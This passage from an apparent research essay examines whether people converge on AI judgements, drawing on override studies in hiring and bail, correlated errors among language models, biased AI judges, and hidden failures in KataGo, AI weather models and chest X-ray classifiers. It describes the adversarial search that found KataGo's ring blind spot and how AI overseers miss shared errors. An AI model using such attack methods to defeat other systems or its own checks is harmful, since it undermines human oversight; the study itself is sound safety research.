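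In a later experiment, small financial incentives helped a little. Some participants gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten for a wrong one, and saw a reminder with every question. Among people with the AI, this raised the share of "I don't know" answers from 2% to 8% and the share of right answers from 11% to 16%. People with the same incentive but no AI answered "I don't know" 41% of the time. The results were similar when the AI's answer appeared automatically.

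Marcoccia and colleagues chose an unreliable AI so that nobody could explain the results as sensible deference to a better source. This only partly rules out that explanation, because the participants had little way of knowing that this AI was bad at these questions. The newer models that the researchers checked got most of the questions right, so someone used to a good assistant had some reason to trust this one. The experiments show that people will accept a wrong answer and feel more confident as a result, even when there is no penalty for declining to answer. They can't show what harm comes from relying on an accurate AI, and the researchers note that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the advice is usually right.

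### Errors that are rare or repeated

In all of these experiments, the AI was wrong far more often than an AI that people have good reason to follow. It was wrong in 23% of cases in the ten pooled datasets, 30% of cases for the panels, about 40% of the 280 low-confidence sentences in the fact-checking study and nearly all of the film questions. People who see a mistake every few minutes have a reason to stay alert. If an AI were right 99% of the time, about 60% of people who judged 50 cases with it would see no mistakes.

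Most participants also worked with the AI for an hour or two at most. The main exception is the doctors in the colonoscopy datasets, who each judged 504 video clips with an AI that was right 79% of the time. Nobody in these studies spent months with an AI that was almost always right. People who did would probably notice fewer errors, since a long record of right answers gives them more reason to trust the next one, though a glaring error might stand out more against that record. An experiment could test this by planting a few wrong answers late in a long run of right ones, but none of these did.

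These experiments also provide little evidence about systematic errors. The researchers scored each case separately and mostly didn't ask whether anyone had recognised a kind of case that the AI always got wrong. Participants would often have struggled to do so, because many never learned the right answers. Glickman and Sharot used an algorithm with a consistent bias, and people adopted the bias.

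An average detection rate isn't enough to fill this gap. If people catch half of an AI's errors, each error might be caught by half of the people, or everyone might catch the same half and miss the rest. A few unaided reviewers would soon expose any systematic error in the first case, but in the second, some systematic errors would go unnoticed however many reviewers there were.

In disputes where the AI was wrong and one person had given the right answer, the tie-breaker also gave the right answer 47% of the time. This is close to the 50% assumed for unaided reviewers in the break-even model. So when one person's disagreement with the AI exposes a real error, it is usually worth asking a few more people who haven't seen the AI's answer, because several of them are likely to see the error too. But this applies only to errors that somebody caught, because when everyone gave the same wrong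 answer as the AI, there was no dispute for a tie-breaker to settle.

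## Field records of overrides and of shared errors

Unlike those short experiments, workplace records cover professionals who used the same algorithm for months or years and were free to reject its advice. If they could tell when a more accurate algorithm was wrong, their overrides should have improved on its decisions.

### Broken legs

In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl described a case in which it is obviously right to override a formula. The formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but it doesn't account for the fact that he has just broken his leg. The swollen calf missing from the patient's record is the same kind of exception.

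Meehl still thought people should be cautious about overriding formulas. *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), which he wrote with Robyn Dawes and David Faust, reviewed studies that compared professionals with simple formulas. Professionals who could override the formula after seeing its answer generally did worse than the formula alone, because they treated too many cases as exceptions. Most reasons people think of for an override are much weaker than a broken leg, which anyone can verify and which almost settles the question.

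Someone who catches every real exception can still do harm by seeing false ones. Suppose a formula is right in 850 of 1,000 cases, and ten of its 150 errors involve a broken leg. A professional spots all ten, but she also overrides the formula in 90 other cases for worthless reasons. The formula was right in about 77 of those 90, so accuracy falls from 85% to under 80%. Her ten real exceptions would offset only about 14 false ones.

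### Managers who overruled a hiring test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms hiring for the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants completed an online questionnaire, and an algorithm rated them green, yellow or red based on which answers had predicted good performance. Managers saw the rating but could hire anyone. The main measure of success was how long new workers stayed. This matters to the firms because they pay for several weeks of training and the median worker leaves after 99 days.

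After a location introduced the test, its new workers stayed about 25% longer. But managers still made many exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant while a green one went without a job. Hoffman and colleagues calculated an exception rate by counting every such pair and dividing by the largest number possible. If three green and two yellow applicants compete for two jobs, a manager who hires one of each has passed over two greens for one yellow, which makes two pairs. Hiring both yellows would have made six, so her exception rate is 33%. The average rate in the study was 22%.

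The researchers compared managers at the same location who had similar applicants. They couldn't check individual exceptions, because a firm never finds out how long a rejected applicant would have stayed. Managers who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner. If managers had made exceptions only when they had useful information that the test didn't capture, those workers should have stayed longer.

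This comparison could mislead because the data don't record whether applicants turned down job offers. If the best green applicants did, a manager who then hired a yellow one would seem to have overruled the test. The comparison could also mislead if some managers happened to get weaker green applicants. Hoffman and colleagues tried several analyses to limit these problems. They also checked whether managers were choosing more productive workers over ones likely to stay longer, and found no sign of this at the firms that measured hourly output.

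Some exceptions may still have been right, since a manager who makes very few may choose them well. Others may reflect a manager's preference for similar people rather than a judgement about the applicant's work. But more convergence on the test would probably have been an improvement for the typical firm in the study. We can't tell from the study whether the exceptions got jobs for a particular kind of applicant whom the test always underrated.

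### Judges who overruled a risk score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 bail decisions by 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. An algorithm scored each defendant on facts such as age and previous arrests, then recommended release or detention. By law, the judges could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again before the case ended. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

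Missing outcomes are a serious problem here because nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released. The researchers assumed the best and then the worst about all of them, and calculated that anywhere from 0% to 98% of the judges could be doing worse than the algorithm.

They narrowed this range by using the close-to-random assignment of cases to whichever judge was on duty, which meant that all the judges saw a similar mix of defendants. If one judge releases everyone below a certain risk score, her cases show the misconduct rate for that whole group, including people like those stricter judges would have detained. When no judge released the whole group, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people she released, fitted a straight line and extended it to a release rate of 100%. Repeating this for different risk scores showed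 how much misconduct the algorithm would have allowed at any release rate. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that leniency alone didn't make a judge look unskilled.

On average, the judges' choices led to a misconduct rate 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm's. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and an estimated 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of defendants at random.

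The evidence that the judges did worse than the algorithm is much stronger than the evidence that they did worse than chance. Of the defendants they released, 15.9% committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if everyone had been released. Since the judges released 83% of defendants, about 9% of those they detained would have committed misconduct, so the judges were apparently detaining the safer people. But the 14.7% comes from extending a line and has a standard error of one point, so the 9% could be wrong by more than ten points.

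The remaining 10%, or about six judges, did better than the algorithm. That estimate has a standard error of six percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from close to zero to a fifth. Judges who did well compared with the algorithm in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too. This suggests lasting differences in skill, but it doesn't prove that the best judges beat the algorithm.

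Angelova and colleagues then looked for what distinguished the better judges, but they set a low bar for that group. It included any judge whose estimated chance of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%. These judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and the defendants concerned looked similar on the facts that the algorithm used. The difference seems to lie in how they used other information:

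- In a survey, the better judges attached more importance to mental health, drug use and money, and the worse ones to demographic factors such as race.
- The worse judges detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which police had arrested somebody else for a serious violent offence while on release.

Years of experience and a law degree didn't predict who was in the better group, though former police officers were less likely to be in it.

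An institution therefore can't tell whose overrides are useful by counting them or looking at CVs. It needs a record of how the overrides turned out, and a court can obtain only part of one. Slightly more than half of the overrides in this city were detentions against the algorithm's advice, and no one can observe how those defendants would have behaved if released. A doctor who orders an unnecessary scan, by contrast, sees the result. The overrides could still have exposed a systematic error, for instance if many judges independently released the same type of defendant against the algorithm's advice and those defendants mostly behaved well. The study reports no search for such patterns.

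Evidence from medical records is mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite one study in which most departures from guidelines on an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification, and another in which doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less often than other people, perhaps because they knew more.

### Agreement for other reasons

Professionals may also follow an algorithm for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes how risky certain decisions are for the judge. For instance, a judge who releases someone on the algorithm's advice may expect less of the blame if that person commits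 a crime.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before an election, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Their behaviour returned to normal shortly after the vote, and misconduct rates hardly changed.

Overrides can be rare because people are afraid to object, even if they privately disagree as much as ever. A hospital that disciplines doctors for overruling its AI, but never for following it, should expect few overrides for this reason. Blind reviews could still reveal the doctors' disagreements, as long as nobody can use the answers against them.

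### Whether human errors have begun to match AI errors

Override records show what people do when they can see an algorithm's answer. Testing whether AI has also changed a group's judgement more widely requires forecasts from before and after AI became common. Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events, has kept such forecasts for years. Theodor Spiro used them for the three studies in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, one of which found the average error correlation of 0.77 between language models.

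In that study, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 568 yes-or-no questions that had resolved between 2019 and 2025. The correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Spiro concludes that the models are in effect a single oracle with some noise, and compares their correlations with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical between human forecasters.

The number is less informative than it looks because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. All forecasters face the same outcome, so part of their error is automatically the same. Suppose two people ignore the question and each pick a random number between 0 and 1. If half of the outcomes are yes, the correlation between their errors will be 0.75, even though their forecasts are unrelated. The comparison with human forecasters is therefore fair only if the human figures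 come from the same kind of question and use the same definition of error.

With a correlation of 0.77, averaging the three models achieves little, because together they are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. But the two random guessers would be almost as redundant by this measure, so it can't show that the models work in similar ways. All three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias.

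In the next study, Spiro tested whether people's forecasts had moved toward the models' answers. The study used 179 questions that were open when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and compared the crowd's last forecast before that November with its first after 1 February 2023. The crowd tended to move toward the models' answers. But this could have happened without any influence from the models, because forecasts usually get closer to the truth as news comes in, and the models' answers also contained information about the truth.

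After allowing for movement toward the actual outcome, Spiro found no clear effect. For every ten-point gap between the models' forecast and the crowd's, the crowd moved an estimated 0.2 points toward the models, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 points away from them to 0.7 points toward them. The study had only about 23% power, so it would miss a real effect of the estimated size more than three times out of four. Spiro calculates that a reliable test would need about 500 questions. The result still counts against a large shift, because even the top of the interval is only 7% of the gap.

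A large shift was unlikely anyway. February 2023 was only two months after ChatGPT's release, and the forecasts used to represent AI advice came from later models that nobody could have consulted then. Metaculus also combines individual forecasts by taking a type of median, which hardly changes if only a few people copy an AI.

The last of the three studies compared the average bias of people and models on five topics. Before ChatGPT, people and models tended to be too ready to expect a yes on the same topics, with a correlation of 0.87. Afterwards, the correlation was −0.28. Spiro suggests that the models had learned existing human biases from their training data. That is plausible, but each correlation rests on five data points, and the change between them was not statistically significant. Shared outcomes are also a problem here, because if many technology projects unexpectedly failed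 in one period, both people and models would look too optimistic about technology.

If Spiro is right, people could make errors similar to an AI's before they ever use one. Using the AI might then entrench those errors by confirming them.

### How AI forecasters compare with the crowd

The models were much less accurate than the crowd, so Metaculus users who ignored them made the right choice, and none of this tests convergence on a more accurate source. Spiro measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared distance between the forecast and the outcome. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. The models scored between 0.16 and 0.18, and the crowd scored 0.084. The models may also have had an advantage, since their training data could have included the answers to some questions. Without the 27% of questions on which all three models were extremely confident and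 right, they scored between 0.21 and 0.25, and the crowd scored 0.10. This correction probably goes too far, because it also removes easy questions that the models got right without having seen the answers.

The models are also old, and they answered from a short description of each question without searching for news. According to Spiro, AI forecasters improved steadily in Metaculus's own tournaments in 2024 and 2025 but remained behind the site's best people. According to a 2026 report, an AI has won one of the site's seasonal cups. That would be a big change, though a single win can be partly luck and doesn't show that the AI beats the crowd's average. Once an AI does beat that average, even expert forecasters will have a good reason to follow it, and repeating Spiro's test would be much more informative.

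### A second AI as the checker

If people's judgements converge on one AI's, a second AI might supply the independent opinion instead. It would be cheap, wouldn't get tired, and might be more accurate than any human reviewer. How well this works depends on how often the two AIs make the same mistakes.

Suppose an AI answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 100 wrong. The table compares three possible checkers, with invented accuracies and error correlations. A checker raises a false alarm when it contradicts a right answer.

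| Checker | Accuracy | Error correlation with the first AI | Errors caught, out of 100 | False alarms, out of 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated AI | 90% | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Similar AI | 90% | 0.5 | 45 | 45 |
| Person | 70% | 0.2 | 43 | 243 |

The similar AI catches only half as many errors as the unrelated one. But it catches slightly more than the person does, with less than a fifth of the false alarms, because its greater accuracy makes up for its higher correlation. It may well be a better checker than the person for ordinary mistakes. These averages could still hide a systematic error that both AIs make and only the person would notice.

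If a question has more than two possible answers, two AIs can both be wrong and still disagree, which would reveal the error. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often they give the same wrong answer instead. On a leaderboard of 71 models answering questions with four options, pairs of models that were both wrong agreed 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

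Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often on wrong answers, but buying from different companies did not guarantee different errors. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between them.

A more recent test suggests that models still share errors in specialised work. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The paper attributes this gap to correlated errors, but weak models outvoting strong ones could also contribute.

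At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, so another model was right on about five sixths of the questions the best model got wrong. With so many models, a few of those right answers may have been lucky guesses, and a user couldn't tell which dissenting model to believe. Disagreement could still be a reason to send a question to an expert, unless it occurred so often that the expert had to check nearly every question.

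### More capable models and their judges

The most accurate models also appear to be the least independent of one another. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, started from the fact that two good models will often agree simply because both are right. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, which makes 82% agreement by chance. Their measure of similarity builds on this formula:

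similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models agree in this sense on 91% of questions, their similarity is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined the formula to count different wrong answers as disagreement and to include the probability each model assigns to each answer. They applied it to 130 models, comparing only models of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern with a different measure.

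This similarity can distort the results when one AI grades another. In Goel and colleagues' tests, nine AI judges marked other models' written answers without seeing the correct answers. They gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family passed 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from a Llama model, although the smaller Qwen was right less often on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41%, against 51% for the Llama).

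Kim and colleagues show why a judge's own accuracy matters too. When they used one model's answers to mark other models, less accurate models scored too high because the mistakes they shared with the judge counted as correct. More accurate models scored too low because their right answers counted as wrong wherever the judge had made a mistake. A weaker AI that supervises a stronger one will therefore have much the same difficulty as a human reviewer.

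A weaker AI can still contribute if its errors differ from a stronger one's. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on answers from weaker ones that had specialised in a task. The stronger models improved most on tasks where the two had been least alike before training. Some questions that the weaker model got right were ones the stronger model got wrong even after training on correct answers. When it was trained on the weaker model's answers instead, the stronger model got 42% of these questions right.

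### Shared blind spots or hard questions

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, challenge these findings about similarity, although one of them also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues. They argue that excess agreement depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, and that both earlier papers left out question difficulty.

Suppose two models each get 95% of the easy questions right and 55% of the hard ones, and that half of the questions are easy and half are hard. Within each half, their errors are unrelated. Each model is wrong on 25% of questions overall, and both are wrong on 10.25%, because their errors fall mostly on the hard questions. That is more than the 6.25% (0.25 × 0.25) we would see if their errors were unrelated across the whole set, so the models could appear to share a blind spot when the same questions are just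 hard for both.

When Jo and colleagues included question difficulty in their baseline, the correlations between models fell sharply, and some became slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model has the same blind spot, the affected questions will seem hard, and the results won't show it. To demonstrate this, they analysed only OpenAI's models and found no excess correlation. It reappeared when they added models from other companies, which could answer some of the questions that OpenAI's models got wrong. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

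For the leaderboard with 71 models, the method can't distinguish between models that are really independent and models that are too similar for it to detect their dependence. For the larger leaderboard, the paper concludes that some real similarity exists, because the models cluster more by developer and design family than by skill.

If a second AI gets the same cases wrong as the first, it will miss those errors, whether the cause is shared training or hard questions. The cause does affect what an institution choosing a checker should do next. If the two models learned from the same flawed data, a model with different training might catch the errors. If the cases are hard for every AI, the institution needs a different kind of evidence, such as a biopsy, or people who find different things hard. Kim and colleagues, like Ghanem, recommend testing each pair separately on cases with known answers.

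## Known cases of rare systematic errors in accurate systems

A test on cases with known answers can reveal only the kinds of error that its cases include. In a Go program, in weather models and in the reading of chest X-rays, people have found errors that a good average score had hidden. How they found these errors gives some idea of whether people whose judgement had converged on the system's would have found them too.

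### A Go program with a blind spot

Go is a board game in which two players place stones on a grid and capture groups that they completely surround. KataGo, a free program released in 2019, is far stronger than any human player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) built a program that beat KataGo in 97% of 1,000 games. Their program loses to most amateurs, who would have no chance against KataGo.

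The adversary wins by steering KataGo into forming a large group of stones in a ring. KataGo greatly overestimates how safe the ring is. Its estimate of its chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before it loses the ring. Extra calculation helps a little, but KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games when it examined 10 million positions before each move, which takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

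Wang and colleagues found this fault through an automated search. They trained a program on games against a frozen copy of KataGo, so it learned to beat that copy rather than to play well. Their first attack got KataGo to end the game too early. They blocked that trick with a simple rule and searched again, and this time they found the ring strategy. The second search took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. One of the researchers, a Go expert, then studied the program's games and used the same strategy without a computer, winning more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

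Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo for practice and game analysis for about three years, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited the fault. They were capable of understanding it. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that amateurs easily learn to recognise the rings and that the defence is easy to explain to a novice. A more likely explanation is that the dangerous positions hardly ever come up when both sides are trying to play well. In the hospital example, reviewers recognised a systematic error only after it had occurred several times, and Go players had almost no cases to review. Convergence would therefore have done little to delay the fault's discovery. It would matter more once such a position was on the board, because a player who accepted KataGo's 99% estimate would see no reason to look at the ring.

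The fault stopped being rare once people knew about it, because an opponent can now cause it on purpose. Similarly, an estimate of an AI's failure rate based on ordinary use can become worthless wherever somebody gains from the failure.

Repairing the fault has proved difficult. In December 2022, KataGo's developer began to start a small share of its training games from ring positions. The original attack soon stopped working, but after further training the attacking program won 47% of its games against a repaired version. Tseng and colleagues then tested three defences:

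- They attacked newer versions of KataGo that had trained on more ring positions. A version from May 2024 still lost 56% of its games, even though it examined 65,536 positions per move.
- They alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The final version could beat all the earlier attackers, but a new one won 81% of its games after less than 5% as much training.
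- They replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different one. The new program had the same weakness.

The attack takes more resources since the repairs, but it is unclear from the 2024 results whether later versions of KataGo still have the fault. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is that these programs learn by playing against themselves. An opponent with the same strength and reasoning may never create the positions that would expose a shared mistake. Other leading Go programs learned in a similar way, and human players have beaten several of them with the same strategy, so a second Go program would have been a poor check on the first.

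### Weather models and broken records

Physics-based weather models use equations for air, heat and water to calculate how the atmosphere will change. AI models learn from decades of past weather and are often more accurate on average. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared three AI models with HRES, the leading physics-based model, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They defined a record as a value more extreme than any in the same place and calendar month between 1979 and 2017. There were about 249,000 records in 2020, counting every location and time separately.

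Over the whole year, all three AI models had smaller errors than HRES for wind, and two of the three did for temperature. But for record-breaking weather, HRES was more accurate than all of them at almost every forecast range. The AI models usually underestimated the severity of record heat and cold, and their errors grew as the weather went further beyond the old record.

Part of the reason is how developers trained these models. Suppose the record is 40°C, and tomorrow has a 30% chance of reaching 42°C and a 70% chance of reaching 36°C. A model trained to minimise squared error will forecast the average, 37.8°C, and so will not forecast a record despite the 30% chance of one. HRES calculates one possible course of the weather, which may be the one that reaches 42°C.

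The comparison is harder to interpret because it covers only days when a record fell. This favours any model that forecasts records often, since its false alarms are never counted. Zhang and colleagues recognised this problem and found that HRES also did better when they selected the days on which a model had forecast a record. But Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later reached a more mixed conclusion in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, which counted both missed records and false alarms in forecasts for 2022 made one to ten days ahead. The table converts their rates into numbers per 1,000 heat records.

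| Model | Records forecast | Records missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | 531 | 469 | 990 |
| GraphCast (AI) | 301 | 699 | 298 |
| Aurora (AI) | 268 | 732 | 112 |
| Pangu-Weather (AI) | 184 | 816 | 182 |

Compared with Aurora, HRES catches 263 more records and raises 878 more false alarms. It is therefore the better source of heat warnings only if a missed record is more than 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm. That seems a reasonable view for a deadly heatwave, but it is a judgement about harm, which accuracy scores don't measure. Biegert and colleagues also found that all four models contained roughly the same amount of information about extremes, although Pangu-Weather consistently had the least. The models differed mostly in how readily they forecast a record, and in principle a statistical correction could fix much of that. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI-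 and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) found that AI models mostly had more potential than physics-based ones after such a correction. That potential is an upper limit, because the method fits the correction to the same outcomes it uses to score the forecasts.

Newer AI models avoid the averaging problem by producing many possible forecasts instead of one. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two of them with the European Centre's set of 50 physics-based forecasts. Between 39% and 45% of heat records in 2022 were hotter than all 50 physics-based forecasts, while only 9% to 21% were hotter than everything the AI models produced. The gap was smaller at weather stations, about 62% for the physics-based forecasts and 51% for the AI models. The ranking became inconsistent when the researchers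 checked the forecasts against a different reconstruction of the weather, and the two reconstructions often differed on whether a record had occurred. The study covers only temperature in a single year, so it doesn't show whether the AI models also do better on storms or heavy rain. For heat, the latest evidence suggests that the weakness came from one way of training AI models, not from AI forecasting in general.

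### Running a physics-based model alongside

Forecasters who had converged on the AI models would eventually have discovered the weakness anyway, because the actual temperatures become known. Comparison with the physics-based model also showed that the AI models' errors were avoidable, since the physics-based model could forecast some of the records they missed. Such a comparison can give forecasters a reason to doubt an AI forecast before the event, when there is still time to issue a warning.

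Such a doubt is usually a false alarm. If HRES forecasts a record every time Aurora does, and also 1,141 times when Aurora doesn't, the figures in the table imply that a record occurs in 263 of those 1,141 cases, or 23%. That is higher than the 10% of disagreements that exposed an AI error in the hospital example. A 23% chance of record heat may well justify checking on hospitals and power supplies, but a forecaster who always sided with the more accurate model would ignore it.

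In Carbon Brief's *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*, Erich Fischer, one of Zhang's co-authors, calls the results a "warning shot" against replacing traditional models too quickly. In a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026), another co-author, Sebastian Engelke, goes further and says that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events. Wessel and colleagues' results weaken that claim for heat, at least if it means that physics-based models are more accurate. But a less accurate second method can still be worth keeping if it makes different mistakes.

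It is uncertain how much the mistakes of AI and physics-based weather models differ. Most AI models still take their starting conditions from physics-based systems, so an error in the estimate of today's weather can spoil both forecasts. The AI models may also be poor checks on one another. Zhang and colleagues found that the AI models' forecasts of records were positively correlated, and concluded that the models tend to err on the same events. Some of that correlation may only reflect shared right answers, as with the language models, but the weather models share training data and all underestimated records, so they probably share some errors.

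### Snellman's warning

A second forecast is useful only if somebody considers it. In *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance* (1977), Leonard Snellman, a scientist at the US National Weather Service, warned that forecasters were starting to rely passively on the computer. A forecaster could come to work, put the computer's guidance into words and go home without using any meteorological knowledge. Snellman called the spread of this habit "meteorological cancer". The guidance at the time came from physics-based models with statistical corrections. Forecasters were therefore converging on the kind of model that now serves as the independent check.

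He blamed incentives as well as laziness. Managers usually criticised forecasters who departed from the guidance and were wrong, but seldom praised those who departed from it and were right. He also doubted that someone who accepted the guidance every day could take over in a crisis, and compared this to asking an athlete to play in a big game without ever practising.

Snellman's best evidence came from forecasts for 16 airports between March and September 1976. When the cloud base was below 1,000 feet, which can be dangerous for aircraft, the forecasters had predicted it 28% of the time and the computer guidance 11%. For poor visibility, the figures were about a third and 13%. Yet the Weather Service's official score rated the two as about equally good. Snellman concluded that the score failed to measure what mattered. He may have been right, but his percentages count only the occasions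 when the bad weather arrived, so they have the same weakness as the tests on broken records. Forecasters who predicted low cloud more often would have caught more of it but also raised more false alarms.

Snellman's evidence that forecasters were getting worse is weak. The quality of Chicago's forecasts fell slightly over six years and then recovered, and he admits that he would need more information to blame reliance on the computer. As a remedy, his region's headquarters began in December 1975 to calculate each week how much each office's rain forecasts had improved on the computer guidance, and to rank the offices. That winter's rain forecasts were the best the region had issued, and for the later parts of the forecast period they beat the guidance by more than ever before. One winter without a comparison group is not enough to show that the ranking caused this, and Snellman was promoting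 his own region's programme. But the idea is sound, because it rewards forecasters for adding accuracy rather than for agreeing or disagreeing with the guidance. Rare errors would need a separate score, because catching one low cloud base hardly changes a six-month average.

### Collapsed lungs without a chest drain

When air leaks into the space around a lung, the lung can collapse, a condition called pneumothorax. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. In a public collection of chest X-rays that many researchers used to train AI, most of the images labelled as pneumothorax already showed a chest drain. An AI can therefore score well by detecting drains. It will then do worst on patients without a drain, who are the most likely to need a diagnosis.

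*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), by Lauren Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, found that an AI for detecting collapsed lungs performed far worse on patients without a chest drain, a common treatment, than its overall result suggested. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 80 of 100 patients with a collapsed lung have a drain. If the AI detects 76 of those 80 and 10 of the other 20, it finds 86% of the collapsed lungs overall but only half of the untreated ones.

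Finding this error required knowing why a patient has a drain. The computer treated a drain like any other clue, but a doctor knows that it is inserted because of the diagnosis, so it can't help a doctor make that diagnosis. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues then had to score the computer separately on images with and without drains. Case-by-case review might have caught individual misses, but a radiologist can't tell from one missed pneumothorax that the computer missed it because there was no drain.

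Researchers have since tried to automate the search for weak subgroups. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) used software that groups together images on which an AI does unusually well or badly, and the groups differed in how many patients had drains. The study also linked drains to an earlier finding that the AI was not equally accurate for men and women. This gap was clear in the ordinary data but no longer statistically significant once the researchers balanced the data to make drains equally common in both sexes. The study is useful evidence about the cause of the gap, but weaker evidence that software can discover such faults alone, because the researchers already suspected drains from earlier work and had labels for them.

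Scoring subgroups separately works only for recorded traits. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that an AI's accuracy can also drop because of properties of the image itself that aren't in any hospital record. Software that detects unusual images finds extreme ones but can miss subtle differences in how a machine took the picture. Grouping images by the AI's internal description of them can also miss the cause of its errors, because training tends to make the AI discard details that seem irrelevant.

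*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that newer systems, which process both images and text, can also have good overall accuracy and still fail on particular diagnoses. The labels in the older X-ray collection came from written radiology reports and nobody had checked them image by image, so the researchers repeated their main test on a second set of X-rays, on which a radiologist had outlined each pneumothorax.

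Convergence could do the most damage when the labels are of that kind. Suppose doctors write their reports after seeing the AI's answer, and they copy it in nine of the ten untreated cases that it misses. The records then list those nine patients as healthy and show only 11 untreated collapsed lungs. The AI found ten of these, so its apparent detection rate is 91% instead of 50%. An expert could suspect the right subgroup, test the AI on it carefully and still conclude that there was no problem.

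### What each way of finding errors requires

The three faults came to light in different ways, and each way has its own blind spots.

| Way of finding errors | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Automated search for failures | Many cheap trials and a clear rule for what counts as a failure | Errors outside the situations it can create |
| Independent physical model | Known laws and outcomes to compare with | Errors that come from shared starting data |
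| Expert review of subgroups | Someone who suspects the right subgroup, and trustworthy labels | Traits that nobody suspected or recorded |

Automated search depends least on human judgement, because the rules of Go determine who has won. It also doesn't need naturally occurring cases, which makes it the most promising method for finding errors that ordinary use would take years to reveal. But it provides little evidence of how often an error will occur in practice. It is also hard to apply to medicine, because even if a program generated millions of altered X-rays, someone would still have to decide which ones show a collapsed lung.

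A physical model also keeps working if everyone has converged on the AI, although people still have to act on the model's warnings. But hospitals have no equations for working out whether an image shows a tumour. Expert review can deal with such questions, though it is the method that convergence threatens most, because experts must both think of the subgroup and supply the right answers.

The damage depends on whether people copy the AI's answers or learn to judge as it does. A radiologist who copies the answers still knows what a chest drain is, and could run the same test as Oakden-Rayner and colleagues if she had labels from before the AI arrived. A radiologist who had learned from the AI to associate chest drains with collapsed lungs might see nothing wrong with its mistakes. Nobody has shown that this happens to radiologists, but it is plausible, because participants in Glickman and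 Sharot's experiments picked up a biased algorithm's errors.

### Errors that nobody has found

These cases can't show how common rare systematic errors are, because they include only errors that someone found. They also come from fields where errors were relatively easy to look for. Anyone can play thousands of games against KataGo, weather forecasts can be checked within days, and the X-rays were public. If fewer errors of this kind are known in fields with private data and slow outcomes, that may only be because fewer people could look for them. The cases also can't show which method finds the most errors, because they include only searches that succeeded.

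Ecologists have a method for counting animals they can't see, which can also give a rough estimate of how many faults in an AI remain undiscovered. Suppose two teams search the same AI for faults. One finds 12 and the other finds 10, with four on both lists. The second team found a third of the first team's faults, so if the searches were independent, it probably found about a third of all the faults. That puts the total at about 30. The teams have found 18 between them, so about 12 remain.

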